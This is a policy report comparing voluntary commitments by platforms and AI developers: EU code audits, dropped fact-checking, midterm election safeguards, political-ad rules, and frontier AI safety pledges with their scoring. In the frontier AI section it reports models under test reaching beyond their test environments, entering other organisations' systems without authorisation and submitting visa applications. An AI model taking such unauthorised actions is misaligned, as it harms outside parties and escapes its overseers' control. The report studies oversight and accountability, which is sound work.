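In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's corrective plan. X promised to improve its ad archive's search function, add a programming interface, and give more information about each ad. It also promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen their applications faster, and remove from its terms the ban on their scraping public posts. A month earlier the Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan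 to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit. The fixes are therefore due around January 2027, more than three and a half years after Twitter left the code and two and a half years after the European Parliament elections of June 2024.

The fine may not stand, because X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Theirs is the first challenge to DSA enforcement to reach that court. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission reached beyond its territory and looked past X's corporate structure to Musk and his unrelated companies. These objections concern jurisdiction and liability, not whether the ad archive worked.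 A Commission spokesperson replied that it had a solid case and was ready to defend it (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Companies that stayed but promised less

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, as on X. Facebook had started the programme in 2016 with its own announcement, which set no end date, and no agreement prevented Meta from ending it without a partner's consent.

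Google withdrew from part of a joint text, the EU Code, under which it was supposed to show fact-checkers' findings next to search results and YouTube videos. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Google's Kent Walker wrote to the Commission that this "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services" and that Google would not commit to it. The letter became public on 16 January. Six days later the Commission published what each company was willing to sign for the next version of the code. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* reported that Google, YouTube and LinkedIn had all dropped their fact-checking commitments.

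The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of fact-checking organisations, then compared the services on this part of the code, using their reports for the second half of 2024. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) lists these findings:

- Google had also removed the feature that showed fact-checkers' verdicts in its search results, which the network considered extremely successful. YouTube had made no effort to add fact-checks.
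- LinkedIn said the commitments were out of proportion to its risks. It had one fact-checking partner for the whole of Europe.
- Microsoft's Bing used fact-checkers' verdicts in search but said little about it, and the company's Copilot assistant apparently did not use them.
- TikTok kept its commitments on the condition that other platforms did the same. It used fact-checks to moderate posts but did not show them to users.
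- Meta's European programme was the best in many respects, though the network was worried about its future after the American decision.

The fact-checkers have a financial interest, because platforms pay some of them, but their complaint is still strong. They thought the code itself was fit for purpose. They objected that companies that had dropped a whole chapter still presented themselves as signatories, and might cite their participation as proof that they were obeying the law.

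Google can fairly reply that dropping a promise is more honest than signing it and ignoring it. According to Axios, it had never used fact-checking in its moderation and had told EU lawmakers privately that this would not change. But its earlier reports gave a different impression. Botan and Meyer gave Google their top rating on two of the three fact-checking commitments for the first half of 2024, months before it abandoned them.

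The coming audits probably also influenced the companies' choices. The Commission endorsed the code under the DSA three weeks after it published those choices, and yearly audits followed from July. Auditors check a company against the commitments it has signed, so a company that expected to fail on one had a good reason to drop it before the audits began. TikTok's condition shows how withdrawals can spread, because each company that leaves a commitment gives the next one an excuse to do the same.

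*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) found that transparency towards fact-checkers was still largely missing a year after the code's status changed, and described fact-checkers as locked out of the system they were meant to support. In August 2026, the EU again told Meta and TikTok to step up their monitoring and fact-checking after a false rumour of an open border helped set off a deadly rush of tens of thousands of people into Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa (AFP, *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking*, 2026).

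### After the accord ran out

The AI Elections Accord's commitments ran only "through 2024", so no signatory had to withdraw. In another letter to technology companies on 16 March 2026, Senator Mark Warner described the accord, the C2PA standard for marking files and a patchwork of state laws as "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before that year's US midterm elections (Warner, 2026). He also called them imperfect and no substitute for a federal law.

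His 2024 letters had asked what the signatories were doing. The new ones, which also went to companies outside the original group such as Canva and Bluesky, recommended six measures to makers of AI and editing tools and ten to platforms. Several of them would close gaps in the accord:

| Matter | Accord, 2024 | Warner's letters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made files | "Working toward" it, "as appropriate" | Attach markers to any media the product makes |
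| Tools sold to other businesses | Mostly outside the accord | Licence terms that oblige the buyer to mark files too |
| Files without a marker | Seek to detect deceptive content | Build or buy software that recognises them, and share the methods |
| Record of fakes found | None | A public database of media that broke the platform's rules |
| Victims of impersonation | No specific promise | A way to report it, and staff who look for it and warn the victims |

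The database would have been the most useful to outsiders, but Warner set no deadline, asked for no figures, and could only say that he would welcome a public commitment.

The companies responded to the coming election individually, if at all. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares the three companies' plans as of 10 June.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
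|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting information | Data from the nonprofit Democracy Works and results from the Associated Press | A banner that sends users to Democracy Works' TurboVote | Links to official sources | Nothing about its chatbot |
| Marking AI-made media | Signed metadata and watermarks, with a public checking tool | Makes no images, video or sound | Watermarks on all its generative products | Labels on ads, and on posts when it detects signed metadata |
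| Misuse of its own AI tools | Ban on mass campaign messages; investigators | Bans, automatic filters, investigators, and published tests | No safeguards described for its image and video tools | No safeguards described |
| Security | Cyber-defence tools for makers of voting systems | Nothing specific to elections | General programmes open to election bodies | Extra protection for public figures' accounts |

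Anthropic described its tests in some detail. Before it added its other safeguards, it had checked how its models responded to legitimate and illegitimate election requests, including requests to run a whole campaign autonomously. This description is one of the more useful parts of any statement because an outsider could in principle repeat the tests.

OpenAI's promise had changed since 2024, when it banned political campaigning outright. In 2026 it prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but let campaigns use its tools for planning, translation, internal briefings and everyday writing. OpenAI wrote that its usage policies allowed this, but Bernard pointed out that the formal policy still banned any use for political campaigning. A user who read both could not be sure which rule applied, nor could anyone checking whether the company enforced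 it.

Some signatories had said nothing new. Microsoft had made several commitments before the 2024 elections, particularly on political deepfakes, but Bernard found no update for 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company that was not among the accord's first signatories, had let its 2024 election page lapse. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy. The lack of updates by June is weak evidence, because several companies had published their 2024 plans later in the year, and Bernard hoped for more before November.

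None of the four statements contains a joint commitment. The accord had a common, if loose, definition of deceptive content, and its signatories had at least set a goal of evaluating the results together. In 2026 each company chose its own subjects, so readers could compare the statements only where they overlapped.

### The November 2026 midterms

In an update on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI said ChatGPT now gave American users data from Democracy Works in every language, with links to official sources. ChatGPT would also show live vote counts from the Associated Press once polls closed. OpenAI had offered makers of voting systems and state election authorities free access to models for cyber-defence. It refused political ads and had set ChatGPT to answer requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons.

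The Brennan Center's October tests confirmed what the cartoons had shown. Google's and Meta's image tools had become easier to misuse, and these were also the two image makers whose election statements described no safeguards for their own generators. In this case the omissions correctly indicated which tools to check, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and a company naturally writes more about safeguards it has already built.

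The partnerships on voting information are harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both used Democracy Works, but Claude did much worse than ChatGPT on voting questions in Dewey Square Group's October test. Part of the gap may be because Anthropic put the official information in a banner beside the answer, while OpenAI built it into the answer. But the models also differ in other ways, and the test may have begun before OpenAI's data was live.

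That autumn, "technical incidents" also restricted political accounts in Brazil and the United States, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 4 November. Most companies' election promises concerned what other people did on their services, and few of the earlier pledges covered the services' own mistakes.

During Brazil's presidential runoff, the country's electoral court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' posts without justification, and ruled that recommending candidates by algorithm was illegal. Meta blamed technical failures and denied political bias. Two weeks later, EU DisinfoLab remarked that Meta had explained itself in public to an extent rarely seen in Europe. Outsiders still could not verify the explanation, because only Meta can see why its software showed a post to fewer people.

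### The EU Code with audits

The EU Code is the main case of a voluntary pledge that gained legal weight without becoming a law. The conversion works like this:

1. The signatories asked for it. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the Board for Digital Services endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July.
2. Very large platforms and search engines that have signed continue to report every six months.
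3. Once a year an independent auditor checks whether each of them has kept its commitments.
4. The Commission uses the code as a benchmark when it decides whether a company has met its duty under Article 35 of the DSA to reduce risks, including risks to elections.
5. If the company has broken Article 35, the Commission can fine it under the DSA. The code itself still has no fines.

Signing a code remains voluntary, but under the DSA's preamble the Commission may take it into account if a platform refuses to join and does not properly explain why. Google and LinkedIn, however, gave explanations when they dropped fact-checking.

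The first reports under the new status came out in March 2026 and covered July to December 2025. According to the Commission's notice on the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, they include separate chapters on elections. The audits matter more, because reviewers of the earlier reports mostly had to take the companies' word. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed that year's audits and risk assessments on 1 December 2026, before companies had published all of them. It is too early to say how the code's first audited year went.

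Earlier DSA audits give some idea of what to expect. KPMG (2026) compared them and reported that results were steadily improving, though content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. KPMG is one of the three firms that carried out most of the early audits, so it was partly reviewing its own audits.

The platform also picks and pays its auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a fairly critical report, with negative findings on matters that the Commission was investigating at the time. X then appears to have replaced the firm, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had reasons unrelated to the report, but the change could make auditors who want a second contract less willing to criticize a platform.

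A bad audit does not force a company to change either. In 2026 FTI Consulting rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, because the site refused to verify users' ages across its service. Pornhub refused again. Only the Commission can penalise a company over such a finding, and EU DisinfoLab's newsletter of 4 November described the Commission's DSA enforcement as understaffed.

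Reports required by law can have the same gaps as voluntary ones. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-made in the year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-made video on the platform.

Legal cases can also end in a new promise. In November 2026, Meta settled a DSA case without a fine by agreeing to let Europeans report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). This promise is much easier to check than most pledges since 2016, because anyone with an account can count the clicks.

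### The EU law on political ads

The EU went further on political advertising and passed a binding law, Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Whoever publishes a political ad must label it, name the sponsor, and say which election it concerns and how much the sponsor paid. A platform may use personal data to target the ad only if people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to that use. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads. Fines for breaches can reach 6 percent of annual turnover.

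These rules cover most of what Facebook, Google and Twitter had promised in 2018 and add the deadlines and penalties that the promises lacked. In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would leave the market, objecting that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably at scale. Meta announced the same decision in July 2025 and called the requirements unworkable.

Google had done the same in Canada in 2019, when a new law required a registry of political ads. Both cases show that a company can comply with a transparency law by not running the ads it covers. The companies' objection has some merit, since even researchers who knew Facebook's own definition well had disagreed about whether many ads met it. But Facebook and Google had sold and archived political ads in Europe for six years under their own definitions, so it was possible to identify such ads to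 some standard.

Some of the harm falls on honest campaigns. A small party that wants to reach voters beyond its existing followers has lost a fairly cheap way to do it, while a party with a large following can still post for free. Buyers who disguise their political ads lose less, and such ads still ran before the 2026 elections in Cyprus and Hungary. Because the platforms officially sell no political ads, they no longer ask these buyers for the disclosures that the law was meant to guarantee.

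### American deepfake laws in court

The United States has no federal counterpart to the DSA or to the EU's advertising law. Many states have passed laws against deceptive AI-made election media, but these must comply with the First Amendment, which protects even false political speech in most circumstances.

California's governor signed two such laws in September 2024. One restricted the distribution of deceptive AI-made election material, and the other required large platforms to block or label it around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued immediately. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law that October and struck down both in August 2025. He held that the distribution law violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields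 online services from liability for what their users post.

X had joined the challenge to the platform law in November 2024, while it was still a signatory of the accord. The two positions are compatible, because the accord let each company decide what was appropriate. But they show that X thought it had agreed only to deal with election deepfakes at its own discretion, which it was willing to promise, while it went to court when a state required it to act.

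Other courts have been less hostile to deepfake laws, at least at an early stage. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota declined to suspend that state's law at Kohls's request, partly because his videos were marked as parody and the law seemed not to cover them. A narrow law aimed at deliberate deception may fare better in court than California's, but it covers less material, and someone still has to enforce it, as the Blakeman ad in New York showed.

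OpenAI says it supports two federal bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media of federal candidates. The other would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observes that neither appears to place any duty on the companies whose models make the fakes.

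## Comparison with frontier AI safety commitments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, the companies that build these models have made voluntary safety promises, usually in short public texts agreed with a government, with no penalty for breaking them. Many of the election pledges took the same form. All seven developers that signed the first set of safety commitments, in July 2023, signed the AI Elections Accord seven months later.

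### What the developers promised

The first set was an agreement with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments:

1. Test models through red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make a model do harm.
2. Work toward sharing information about dangers with other companies and governments.
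3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Let users know when sound or pictures are AI-made.
6. Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their suitable uses.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

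The fifth commitment overlaps with the AI Elections Accord and is firmer. In 2023 the companies agreed to "develop robust mechanisms" for marking AI-made media, while in the accord they promised only to work toward marking it. But the 2023 promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. A company therefore did not have to mark media made by its existing image tools, or by a new model that was no more powerful than the best already released. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House widened the scope to models more powerful than the best each company already had. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

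The second set came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers as well as American ones. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it the company would:

1. assess a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
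2. set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
3. explain how its safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. set out what it would do if a model reached one.

In the frontier AI safety commitments, the companies agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all. No AI company had promised to hold back a whole model to protect an election.

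The third set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Their companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier sets but not this one.

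*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outsider checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from all three. The companies also agreed to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation.

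The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced five of them after meeting the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
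| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have independent board members meet and review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last date is also worded more weakly than the others, since a company that aimed to hold the meeting but did not would still have kept its word. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes this wording from the White House.

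### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the first set. They worked as follows:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the text.
2. They collected what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside tests.
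3. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and justified each with a source and a quotation.
4. The whole team settled disagreements.

For instance, a company counted as having "empowered" its trust and safety team if it named the team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection AI met this test.

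The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made media | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
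| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ only because Palantir gets no credit on this commitment in the paper's text but full marks in its tables. The commitment had the worst result under either figure.

The score for marking media is inflated because half of the sixteen companies did not generate audio or images and got full marks automatically. The other eight still averaged 84 percent. In later tests, 15 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with popular AI tools in September 2026 carried a marker, which supports this fairly high score.

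A score of zero could mean that a company had broken its promise, or that it had kept it but published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its weight security in detail, because that would help someone trying to steal the weights. The Brennan Center's ratings for the AI Elections Accord have the same weakness. Their average of 66 percent cannot be compared with the 53 percent here, because the Brennan Center also gave credit for partial answers.

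The evidence is stronger for public reporting. The companies had promised to publish the safety evaluations of major new models, and only five of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) met that indicator. The others still have a defence, because the commitments applied only to sufficiently powerful models, and Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it qualified.

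The scoring also depended a good deal on judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 percent, compared with about half expected by chance. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the vague text. One indicator is simply that the company protects children. Meta met it through partnerships with child protection groups, although the encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse.

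The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the best scores, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. This gap may be a poor measure of the pledge's effect, because large developers that were already testing their models had less to change. Every company reported what its models could do, information that companies also use to sell them.

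### Scoring the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so outsiders could check on that day whether a company had published its framework. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It judged the quality of the published policies as written and, where it had evidence, considered whether companies had carried them out. The letter grades are therefore more subjective than Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no scores or a count of which companies had published which policies.

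By the February 2025 deadline, ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several developers with specifically addressing serious risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

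Some frameworks included escape clauses. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. TikTok attached the same kind of condition to its fact-checking commitments under the EU Code. A developer can defend such a condition, since holding back a dangerous model achieves less if a competitor releases one. But it also allows companies to abandon their commitments when one of them fails to act.

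In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them are among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) were missing from the list ten months after the deadline.

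Companies can weaken a framework after publishing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. They found that the industry was weakest on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Four of the companies did not answer the institute's survey, including xAI and Mistral, which had promised in Seoul to be open with the public about their safety work.

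### The two fields side by side

| | AI Elections Accord, 2024 | EU Code, 2022 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | None, though the promises ended with 2024 | Six months to act, seven to report | None | Framework by February 2025 | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Numbers | None | Many figures to report, no targets | None | Thresholds that each company sets | Minimum standards, due in January |
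| Outside testing | None promised | Independent audits of the largest platforms | Red-teaming by outside experts | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An external auditor |
| Reporting | Publish policies, with no schedule | Every six months for the largest platforms | A public report on each major new model | A public framework; sensitive details to governments | Auditors report to a board committee |
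| Exit | Expired | Companies can drop commitments or leave | Meant to last until regulation replaces it | Companies can change their approach if they explain why | Law may replace it |

The safety commitments now do better than the AI Elections Accord on deadlines, but they still lack the EU Code's regular country-by-country reports in a common format. A deadline is useful even when companies miss it, because outsiders can see that they missed it without inside information. The public learned in this way that the signatories of the 2018 EU Code had never appointed the reviewer they promised. Likewise, anyone will be able to ask on 1 January 2027 which auditors the six companies have hired.

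The Seoul text goes further than any of the election pledges in committing companies to measurable limits. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". An election equivalent would be a promise to withdraw an image tool if it produced fake ballots in more than a stated share of tests, and no company made one. But each developer sets its own thresholds, and the vagueness that The Midas Project found makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has reached one.

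### What outsiders can test

Most of the products covered by election pledges are open to the public. CCDH needed only ordinary accounts and 40 prompts to test which image tools would make fake election pictures, and Global Witness tested the platforms' ad review by submitting ads. When a company disputed the results, other people could repeat the test.

Outsiders can test released AI models in the same way, but several of the commitments concern things that happen before release or never become public. Outsiders cannot legally try to steal model weights to test the defences, and they cannot watch how a company responds when a model in training reaches a threshold. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed happened during the companies' own tests. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman on another case, in which an Anthropic model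 under test submitted visa applications. An organisation affected in this way may notice something odd, but it cannot easily tell that an AI model is responsible or how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

The visa incident prompted the first action of the administration's AI task force, which told the companies to report such incidents. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). None of the election pledges led to a general instruction to report failures. Twitter, for example, did not have to tell anyone how many fake networks it had missed.

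By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, so it could run tests that the public couldn't. Wang and colleagues credited only these two of the sixteen White House signatories with sharing information with the government. The election authorities in India and Brazil had no similar access. They could report posts to a platform but couldn't examine the software that spread them.

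But a government tester's usefulness to the public depends on its independence and openness. In September 2026 the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, objected to a confidential process and asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Two months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester that reports to the White House may find it harder to criticise companies whose accord the president has just signed.

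Companies will choose the auditors under the new accord, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act. X seems to have replaced its first auditor under that act after a critical report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's provision for independent assessments a giant loophole and asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is still relevant.

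### How the commitments end

Unlike the AI Elections Accord, the 2023 White House commitments have no end date. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI, which built on the commitments, was later revoked, but nobody cancelled the commitments themselves. A company that stops keeping them therefore cannot cite an expiry date, which the accord's signatories could do in 2026.

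However, Wang and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring the commitments or telling the public about progress, and recommended that companies publish a report six months after signing any future pledge. Anthropic already had a web page listing its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each. The page reflects the company's own view of its record, but it makes a dropped commitment easier to notice.

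The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. This is a reasonable rule for a new field, and it is better than having no rule, as was the case when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and no agreement required it to justify the decision. But the rule requires only an explanation, so a company can weaken its thresholds and still comply.

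### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring safety tests of frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing that week for a vote on their own AI bill.

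*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Backers | What sets it apart | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
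| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model | New |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Evaluators with a legal right to work inside companies would not depend on an invitation, as the academics in Facebook's 2020 election study did.

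The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the first version, which had two Republicans among its main backers and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Companies would therefore not get the single set of rules they might have wanted from a federal law, which may make the bills harder to pass.

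### Whether pledges prepare the law or delay it

The Biden administration presented its commitments as preparation for law. The 2023 text called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. When more companies signed that September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. The executive order followed in October, three months after the first signatures.

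Speed is the best argument for this view. The Seoul signatories had nine months to publish their frameworks, and the six companies in the 2026 accord have three months to hire auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law, if it ever did. Pledges can also give legislators something to copy. METR notes that guidance under the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 now covers the kind of safety policy that companies began publishing voluntarily in 2023. In elections, the EU Code began as a voluntary text and became a benchmark that regulators use under the Digital Services Act.

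Critics suspect that pledges make a law seem less necessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project argued that governments must make sure companies do not profit from the reputation they gain by making safety promises they don't keep. Both describe how pledges could delay laws, though neither says outright that they do.

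The clearest evidence that voluntary commitments delay binding rules comes from elections. In an internal memo, Facebook credited India's voluntary code with helping it avoid an "onerous" court order. No comparable document about frontier AI has become public, but the Trump administration has openly favored voluntary measures. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the industry accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

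Congress's inaction is weak evidence for either side. Congress had repeatedly failed to pass the Honest Ads Act, so it may not have needed an accord as an excuse. The two strongest frontier AI bills appeared about two months after the White House signing, which suggests that the accord did not stop legislators from proposing laws. It is still unknown whether the accord makes them less willing to vote for one.

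A pledge's effect seems to depend largely on what the government that obtained it wants to do next. The European Commission said from the start that it might regulate if the EU Code fell short, and by 2022 it had a law it could attach the code to. The Biden administration wanted binding rules but relied on an executive order, which its successor could revoke without a vote in Congress. The companies' voluntary commitments outlasted the order, but by then no government office was responsible for checking them.
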